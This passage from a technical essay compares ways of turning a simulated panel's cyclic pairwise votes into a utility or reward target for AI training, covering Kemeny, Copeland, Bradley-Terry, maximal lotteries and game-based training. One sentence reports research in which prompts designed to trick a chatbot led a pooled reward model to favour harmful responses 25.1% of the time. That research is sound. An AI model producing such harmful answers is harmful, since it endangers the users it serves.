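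Mazeika and colleagues also describe an optional last step that fills in unasked pairs with the fitted model's confident predictions and then fits again. If 85% counted as confident, this would add a win for the carbon tax in a pair the panel never voted on. Random selection of pairs doesn't have this bias against completing a cycle, but it still leaves some pairs unasked. Jiang and colleagues note that when pairs are missing, inconsistency can also occur in loops of four or more outcomes without appearing in any complete triad.

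### A separate variance for each outcome

Letting the variances differ changes the winner in the example. The best Thurstonian fit gives the carbon tax a much larger variance than the other two outcomes. The carbon tax could, for example, have a mean of 6.75 and a standard deviation of 100, while falling poverty and the rate rise have means of 0.95 and 0 and standard deviations of 1. The predicted shares are then 52% for the carbon tax over falling poverty, 75% for falling poverty over the rate rise, and 47% for the rate rise over the carbon tax.

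This fit reverses only one majority and returns the Kemeny ranking A, B, C. Its log-likelihood of about −194.6 is much better than Bradley-Terry's. But the extra noise is hard to justify, because the panel is about equally divided on all three outcomes. Forty personas rank the carbon tax first, 25 second and 35 last, and the other two outcomes have similar counts, though not necessarily in the same order.

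The means also make a poor utility target. The gap between the carbon tax and falling poverty is about six times the gap between falling poverty and the rate rise, although the model predicts a nearly even split on the first pair and a 75% majority on the second. Raising the carbon tax's variance further keeps improving the fit slightly and widens the first gap in proportion, so the variance has no best value. Gambles evaluated with these means would give results that depend mostly on where the software stopped. Longer lists give each outcome more comparisons and should constrain the variances better, but it would still be useful to check whether the order stays the same when all variances are equal.

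### Personas as hidden context

A fit to pooled votes has no information about which persona cast each vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects the answers but is missing from the data, such as an annotator's identity or the criterion they applied. They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit to pooled answers orders the options by Borda count if every pair is equally likely to come up and each option has a free score. The result holds even with the penalty that keeps scores finite.

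They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The information is a small nuisance to them but very valuable to the low-income minority. The fit gives it a low score because each comparison records only which option a user prefers, not how much it matters to them.

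Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the fit recovers the order of average utilities if the hidden differences act like independent noise with the same distribution for every option. In general, no method that uses only pooled comparisons, including Kemeny's rule and Copeland's rule, can always recover this order, even with unlimited data. The Bradley-Terry order can differ from the order of average utilities even when the panel has no cycles and the majority agrees with those averages on every pair.

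They also propose a check. Their model fits a mean and a variance for each option with the same formula as the Thurstonian model above, then calculates

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average noise variance)

A low r² means that hidden context accounts for much of the variation. One test used a dataset in which some annotators had picked the more helpful of two chatbot responses and others the more harmless one. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 for the two combined. The model had no labels for the two criteria, so the drop is good evidence that r² can detect when a dataset combines groups with different aims.

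Pooling also changed how harmful responses ranked. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of cases when trained only on harmlessness comparisons, and in 25.1% when trained on both sets.

For the running example, r² is only about 2% with equal variances. This correctly indicates that the scores reveal little about any individual persona, but it doesn't show whether there is a cycle. The panel that splits 48 to 52, 58 to 42 and 43 to 57 has nearly the same r² and no cycle, so telling the two panels apart requires the cyclic part of the margins.

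### Strength of support or noise

The best argument for the fit is that it uses the size of every majority. Copeland's rule gives one point for each win, so falling poverty's win over the rate rise counts the same as the carbon tax's win over falling poverty. The fit gives more weight to the first win because 75 personas support it and only 65 support the second. Fewer personas also rank falling poverty last (25) than the carbon tax (35) or the rate rise (40). Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a broadly acceptable compromise, although critics object that choosing it favours bland options over distinctive ones.

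The result can even be the right one by average utility. If each persona's first, second and third choices have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the averages are 1.10 for falling poverty, 1.05 for the carbon tax and 0.85 for the rate rise. But this assumes that every persona's preferences are equally strong and evenly spaced. If the 40 personas who rank the carbon tax first valued it at 3 instead of 2, its average would rise to 1.45 and it would come first. The votes would stay the same, because the size of a majority doesn't measure how strongly personas prefer an outcome.

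The main objection is that the fit explains disagreement as noise. Halpern and colleagues make this point about reward models in general, which treat annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting answers as imperfect readings of one common judgement. For the example, one can check this explanation against the personas' rankings. If each persona drew its own Gumbel noise once per outcome and ranked the three totals, the fitted scores would predict the following numbers:

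| Ranking | Predicted personas | Actual personas |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 21 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 16 | 35 |
| C, A, B | 13 | 25 |
| B, A, C | 21 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 15 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 14 | 0 |

The model predicts rankings spread over all six orders, with half the personas in each cyclic direction. A panel drawn from this model would have a spin between about −20 and 20 in 95% of cases, but the actual spin is 100. Independent noise therefore does not credibly explain these votes, and a larger panel with the same shares would make the mismatch clearer.

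The noise assumption also affects how a trained model would behave. Because the scores are so close, the model would be nearly indifferent among the three outcomes and would choose falling poverty over the carbon tax 52% of the time. However, no persona is indifferent between any two of the outcomes, and 65 personas prefer the carbon tax to falling poverty.

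## Choosing a rule and checking the resulting target

The three rules produce three different targets for the same 100 personas. As before, A is the carbon tax, B is falling poverty and C is the rate rise.

| | Kemeny | Copeland | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | A, B, C | A, B and C tied | B, A, C |
| Majorities kept, out of 3 | 2 | none | 1 |
| Votes matched, out of 300 | 180 | 150 (ties count half) | 150 |
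| Same result on redrawn panels | 70% | 97% | 53% |
| Fewest personas whose removal changes the result | 5 | 20 | 3 |

Kemeny's order matches the most majorities and the most votes. A random ranking would match 150 votes on average, so Bradley-Terry does no better than chance at matching votes. The redrawn panels are random samples from the original panel, as in the third section. Copeland's result is the most stable across these panels, but only because it leaves the cycle unresolved.

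### Adding and removing outcomes

If the researcher removes the rate rise from the list, Bradley-Terry reverses its earlier order and puts the carbon tax above falling poverty. If the researcher removes falling poverty instead, Kemeny's rule also reverses its earlier order and puts the rate rise above the carbon tax. In both cases, the votes on the remaining pair are unchanged.

When only two outcomes remain, all three rules rank them by majority vote. In a cycle of three, removing one outcome therefore reverses the order of the other two exactly when the rule had ranked them against the majority vote. This happens for one pair under Kemeny's rule and two under Bradley-Terry.

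Without cycles or ties, Kemeny's and Copeland's orders don't depend on the list in this way, but Bradley-Terry's can. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 made-up comparisons based on the colour example from the section on Copeland's rule, in which three voters in five like blue best. Given a choice between red and blue, a model trained on a Bradley-Terry reward nearly always answered blue. When the researchers added green, which was nobody's favourite, the model nearly always answered red.

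### Which rule for which purpose

Formal conditions are not much help in choosing a rule for a cyclic panel. As Nasipuri and colleagues point out, every rule trivially meets the majority order condition if there is a cycle, because there is then no majority order to return. The choice has to depend on what the target is for:

- **Choices between two listed outcomes:** Kemeny's rule is the natural choice, since its order matches the most votes. If the list may contain near-duplicates, ranked pairs is safer.
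- **Votes with unreliable margins:** Copeland's rule only needs the right winner on each pair. It also suits a researcher who would rather report a tie than break a cycle arbitrarily.
- **Gambles and choice probabilities:** These need gaps between scores, which only the random-utility fit estimates. The gaps are informative if the cyclic part of the margins is small, which it isn't in the example.
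- **The panel's favourite:** The researcher should first look for a Condorcet winner. Kemeny's and Copeland's rules always put it first, but Bradley-Terry may not.

How hard the training pushes also matters. Suppose the researcher uses the scores as a reward, and the model is free to name any outcome. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result of such training, in which the probability of outcome y is proportional to

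(probability before training) × e^(β × score of y)

where a larger β means stronger optimisation. If the model named each of the three outcomes equally often before training, β = 50 would make it name falling poverty about 97% of the time. Yet the scores themselves predict only a 52 to 48 split between falling poverty and the carbon tax. Under strong optimisation, the choice of rule can therefore matter a great deal even if the scores are nearly equal.

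### Checks before training

The following checks need no new votes:

1. Redraw the panel, say 1,000 times, keeping each persona's votes together. Apply the rule each time and record how often each pair keeps its order.
2. Look for small groups of personas whose removal changes the order.
3. Leave out each outcome in turn and apply the rule to the rest.
4. Apply the other rules to the full list.
5. List every pair whose order changes in any of these checks.

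The second check is stricter than the first because it looks for the worst case. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a fast version for Bradley-Terry rankings. The method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two scores, drops the most influential votes and refits the model. The refit confirms any change the method reports, but the method can miss other changes.

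Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping 0.003% of its votes was enough to change which model came first. MT-Bench is a smaller set of comparisons, and its rankings were more robust, probably because it uses expert annotators and carefully written prompts.

With a fixed panel, dropping whole personas makes more sense than dropping single votes. In the example, removing three of the 35 personas who rank the outcomes B, C, A puts the carbon tax first under Bradley-Terry. Removing five of the 40 who rank them A, B, C produces a tie under Kemeny's rule between the rankings A, B, C and B, C, A. The researcher can then check those personas' answers for inconsistency.

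In the example, Kemeny's rule and Bradley-Terry agree in all these checks only that falling poverty ranks above the rate rise. Both rules also produce this order in at least 97% of redrawn panels. The position of the carbon tax is unsettled.

It is better to keep the scores and publish the list of unsettled pairs with them, so that nobody mistakes the order of the scores in those pairs for the panel's view. Giving both outcomes in each unsettled pair the same score is often impossible. Here the carbon tax would need the same score as both falling poverty and the rate rise, while falling poverty still scored higher than the rate rise.

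### The accuracy ceiling

Researchers often measure a target or a trained model by how many of the panel's majorities it matches. Since no utility function can match every majority in a cycle, the highest possible accuracy is

1 − F/m

where m is the number of pairs with a majority and F is the smallest number of majorities that a ranking has to overrule. In the example it is 2/3, so a target with 67% accuracy is as good as any.

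A ranking that overrules the fewest majorities is called a Slater order. It can differ from the Kemeny ranking, which might overrule two narrow majorities to keep one large one. *Tournament Ranking* (2026) studies the same problem in sport, where the goal is to rank players with as few upsets as possible. In the worst case, finding a Slater order is computationally hard, and *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (2021) shows that even deciding whether a given option can come first is hard. For 40 outcomes, the integer program for Kemeny's rule should usually find a Slater order with every margin set to 1.

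The number of cyclic triads gives a rough idea of the ceiling without this calculation. If there are n outcomes, c cyclic triads and no ties, then

c/(n − 2) ≤ F ≤ c

The lower limit holds because every cyclic triad contains an overruled pair, and each pair belongs to n − 2 triads. The upper limit holds because, whenever a cycle remains, some outcome beats another that has at least as many wins. Reversing that result reduces the number of cyclic triads by at least one, so at most c reversals remove every cycle.

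The rough estimate in the fourth section was 10 to 100 cyclic triads among 40 outcomes. With 10, the ceiling is between 98.7% and 99.9%. With 100, it is between 87% and 99.6%. The second range is too wide to be useful, so the researcher should calculate F.

At the other extreme, a coin toss could decide every majority. *Asymptotic Lower Bounds for the Feedback Arc Set Problem in Random Graphs* (2024) cites a result by de la Vega that F is then almost certainly at least m/2 − 1.73n^1.5 for large n. With all 69,378 pairs among 373 outcomes, this puts the ceiling at most at about 68%.

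Both limits assume the panel has voted on every pair. Missing pairs can hide cycles, as the section on Kemeny's rule describes, and hidden cycles raise the ceiling.

Small panels also limit accuracy, independently of cycles. In the third section's example of six fresh voters and a 60% majority in the population, a target that matched the population perfectly would score only about 75% on the pairs without a tie. The distinction between this limit and the ceiling due to cycles matters when interpreting a figure such as the assembly's 90.6%.

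The ceiling can also be used to detect cycles in models trained directly on the votes. If such a model's accuracy over all polled pairs is above the ceiling, its own preferences must contain a cycle, but accuracy below the ceiling doesn't rule one out.

### A floor under the loss

Cycles also limit how well scores can predict the pair shares. In the example, the average loss per vote is 0.058 higher with the best Bradley-Terry scores than with the panel's actual shares, and more training can't close this gap.

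Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) derive a general lower limit for this gap in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. They add up the log-odds of the three pair shares around a triad and call the result the cycle sum. Scores can fit all three shares only if the sum is zero. In the example, it is 0.62 + 1.10 + 0.41, or about 2.12. The lower limit grows with the square of the cycle sum. Here it is 0.016, and the actual gap is 0.058. The cycle sum can differ from zero even without a majority cycle, so the loss can have a floor even when the accuracy ceiling is 100%.

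Dong and Yu are mainly interested in reward models that score a description of each option instead of giving each option a free score. Vague descriptions can hide a cycle. If the carbon tax and the rate rise have the same description, they must get the same score, and there is no longer a cycle among three separate options. More detailed descriptions lose less information but expose more cycles.

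In tests on artificial data and on human preferences for jokes and sushi, the total loss was often lowest at a medium level of detail. The increase at higher levels of detail probably comes from imperfect fitting. If a longer description includes everything in the shorter one, a model can give the same scores without using the extra detail, so the lowest achievable loss on the same votes can't rise. These results therefore aren't a reason to make the descriptions vaguer.

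### Maximal lotteries

Researchers who would rather not force an order on a cyclic panel can instead choose among the outcomes by lottery, with probabilities that depend on the margins. One lottery beats another if an outcome drawn from the first has, on average, a positive majority margin over an outcome drawn from the second. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn later developed it.

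For the example, the maximal lottery is 50% carbon tax (A), 20% falling poverty (B) and 30% rate rise (C). Its average margin against each outcome is exactly zero:

- Against A: 0.2 × (−30) + 0.3 × 20 = 0
- Against B: 0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × (−50) = 0
- Against C: 0.5 × (−20) + 0.2 × 50 = 0

In any cycle of three, each outcome's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Falling poverty ranks first under Bradley-Terry but has the lowest probability in the lottery, because the margin between the rate rise and the carbon tax is the smallest. If some of the rate rise's probability were moved to falling poverty, the carbon tax would beat the lottery.

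Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue for this method. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets a probability of 100%. Near-duplicates also do less damage than under the other rules. If the researcher adds C′, the slightly larger rate rise from earlier sections, or the Moon base from the section on Copeland's rule, the added option gets a probability of zero and the other probabilities stay the same. But Halpern and colleagues warn that approximate duplicates can still change the lottery.

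The lottery still depends on the list in other ways. In the example, the carbon tax has a higher probability than the rate rise, but if the researcher removes falling poverty, the rate rise gets 100%. Removing an outcome leaves the result unchanged only if that outcome had zero probability.

The probabilities are also imprecise, with standard errors of 9 to 10 percentage points for a panel of 100 like the one in the example. A small change in the panel can also make them jump. If the three groups had 49, 31 and 20 members, the carbon tax would have a probability of 60%. If two personas then moved from the second group to the first, the carbon tax would become a Condorcet winner and its probability would rise to 100%. Ma and colleagues add a penalty that makes the lottery unique and limits how much it can change when the margins change slightly, but the result is only approximately a maximal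 lottery.

### Training by playing a game

A maximal lottery is also the best strategy in a two-player game in which each player picks an outcome and the payoff is the majority margin. This suggests a way to train language models without a reward. In Nash learning from human feedback, a model produces answers that compete with those of an opponent, often an earlier version of itself, and learns to do as well as possible against the strongest opponent. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the ideal result is a maximal lottery if indifferent people choose at random.

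In the colour experiment, when the simulated preferences formed a symmetric cycle among red, green and blue, a model trained this way named each colour about a third of the time. The model trained on a reward always named the same colour, which happened to be green. In the earlier example with a majority for blue, the game-trained model answered blue whether or not green was on the list. These results are encouraging, but the task had only three one-word answers, so they don't show how well the method works on long lists.

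Halpern and colleagues also report a theoretical advantage for maximal lotteries. Suppose every voter values each option between 0 and 1 and votes by a Bradley-Terry model, with η measuring how reliably voters pick the option they value more. For large η, the best achievable average value is at most about η/2 times what a maximal lottery achieves. No method that sees one comparison per voter can guarantee a better ratio. Choosing the option with the highest Bradley-Terry score can give a ratio about twice as large, or larger.

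*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) shows that many payoffs would still favour a Condorcet winner, so the method doesn't depend on the exact margins. However, with smooth payoffs, no such game can make a model's answers exactly match the distribution of people's preferences. The probabilities in a maximal lottery don't match it either. In the example, 35% of the personas rank falling poverty first, but its probability in the lottery is only 20%.

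### Models with a cyclic part

Game-based training needs a model that predicts who would win each comparison, and a Bradley-Terry model would remove the cycles again. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, propose a model that keeps them. It gives each option a score and also a vector, which for the simplest version is an arrow in a plane. The log-odds of x over y are

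score of x − score of y + cyclic term(x, y)

The cyclic term depends on the two arrows and changes sign when x and y swap places. In the running example, the scores are 0.07 for the carbon tax, 0.16 for falling poverty and −0.23 for the rate rise, and the cyclic term is 0.71 in favour of the majority's choice in each pair. Together, these values reproduce all three pair shares.

Huang and Li's group prove that, for any fixed vector length, a model with only the vectors can't represent every cycle together with an option that beats all its members. The separate score solves this problem, because a high enough score makes that option beat every member of the cycle.

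On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model can pick the best of several answers, the combined model improved accuracy from 56.4% to 57.6% with a small base model and from 70.1% to 71.0% with a larger one. These gains are small, and removing a component of the method improved the score by 0.6 points in one configuration, so differences of this size may not mean much. The benchmark mostly tests factual accuracy, safety and similar qualities, where cycles are probably rare.

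In the example, using only the score part as a utility target gives the Bradley-Terry order B, A, C again. In practice, training also doesn't fully separate the two parts. The theory requires the vectors to average zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the cyclic part probably contained some of the ranking information.

### Why a lottery is not a utility target

A maximal lottery gives the probability of choosing each outcome, whereas a utility target has to give every outcome a value. If one of 40 outcomes is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it 100% and the other 39 0%, so it doesn't rank those 39 against each other.

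The probabilities are not utilities, even within a cycle. Suppose the groups of 35 and 25 in the example swapped sizes, so that 25 personas ranked the outcomes B, C, A and 35 ranked them C, A, B. Kemeny's rule would still return A, B, C, but the lottery would give 30% to the carbon tax, 20% to falling poverty and 50% to the rate rise, which Kemeny's rule ranks last.

Brandl and Brandt's *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) shows that if the combined preferences need not be transitive, a method based on majority margins can satisfy Arrow's other conditions for lotteries. The method assigns a number to each pair of outcomes instead of one to each outcome, so 40 outcomes require 780 numbers instead of 40. The combined preferences can still cycle.

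Whether this matters depends on what the model does. A chatbot that names a different favourite colour in each conversation does no harm, and a lottery seems fairer than an arbitrary winner. A model that favours a carbon tax in half of its conversations and a rate rise in another 30% is much less attractive, especially if it also has to make multi-step plans.

Halpern and colleagues describe a compromise that keeps several weighted reward functions that together reproduce the pair shares. In the example, one utility function for each of the three groups would do this exactly. But the researcher still has to decide which function the model should follow each time, and drawing one at random would again make the model's preferences vary between conversations.
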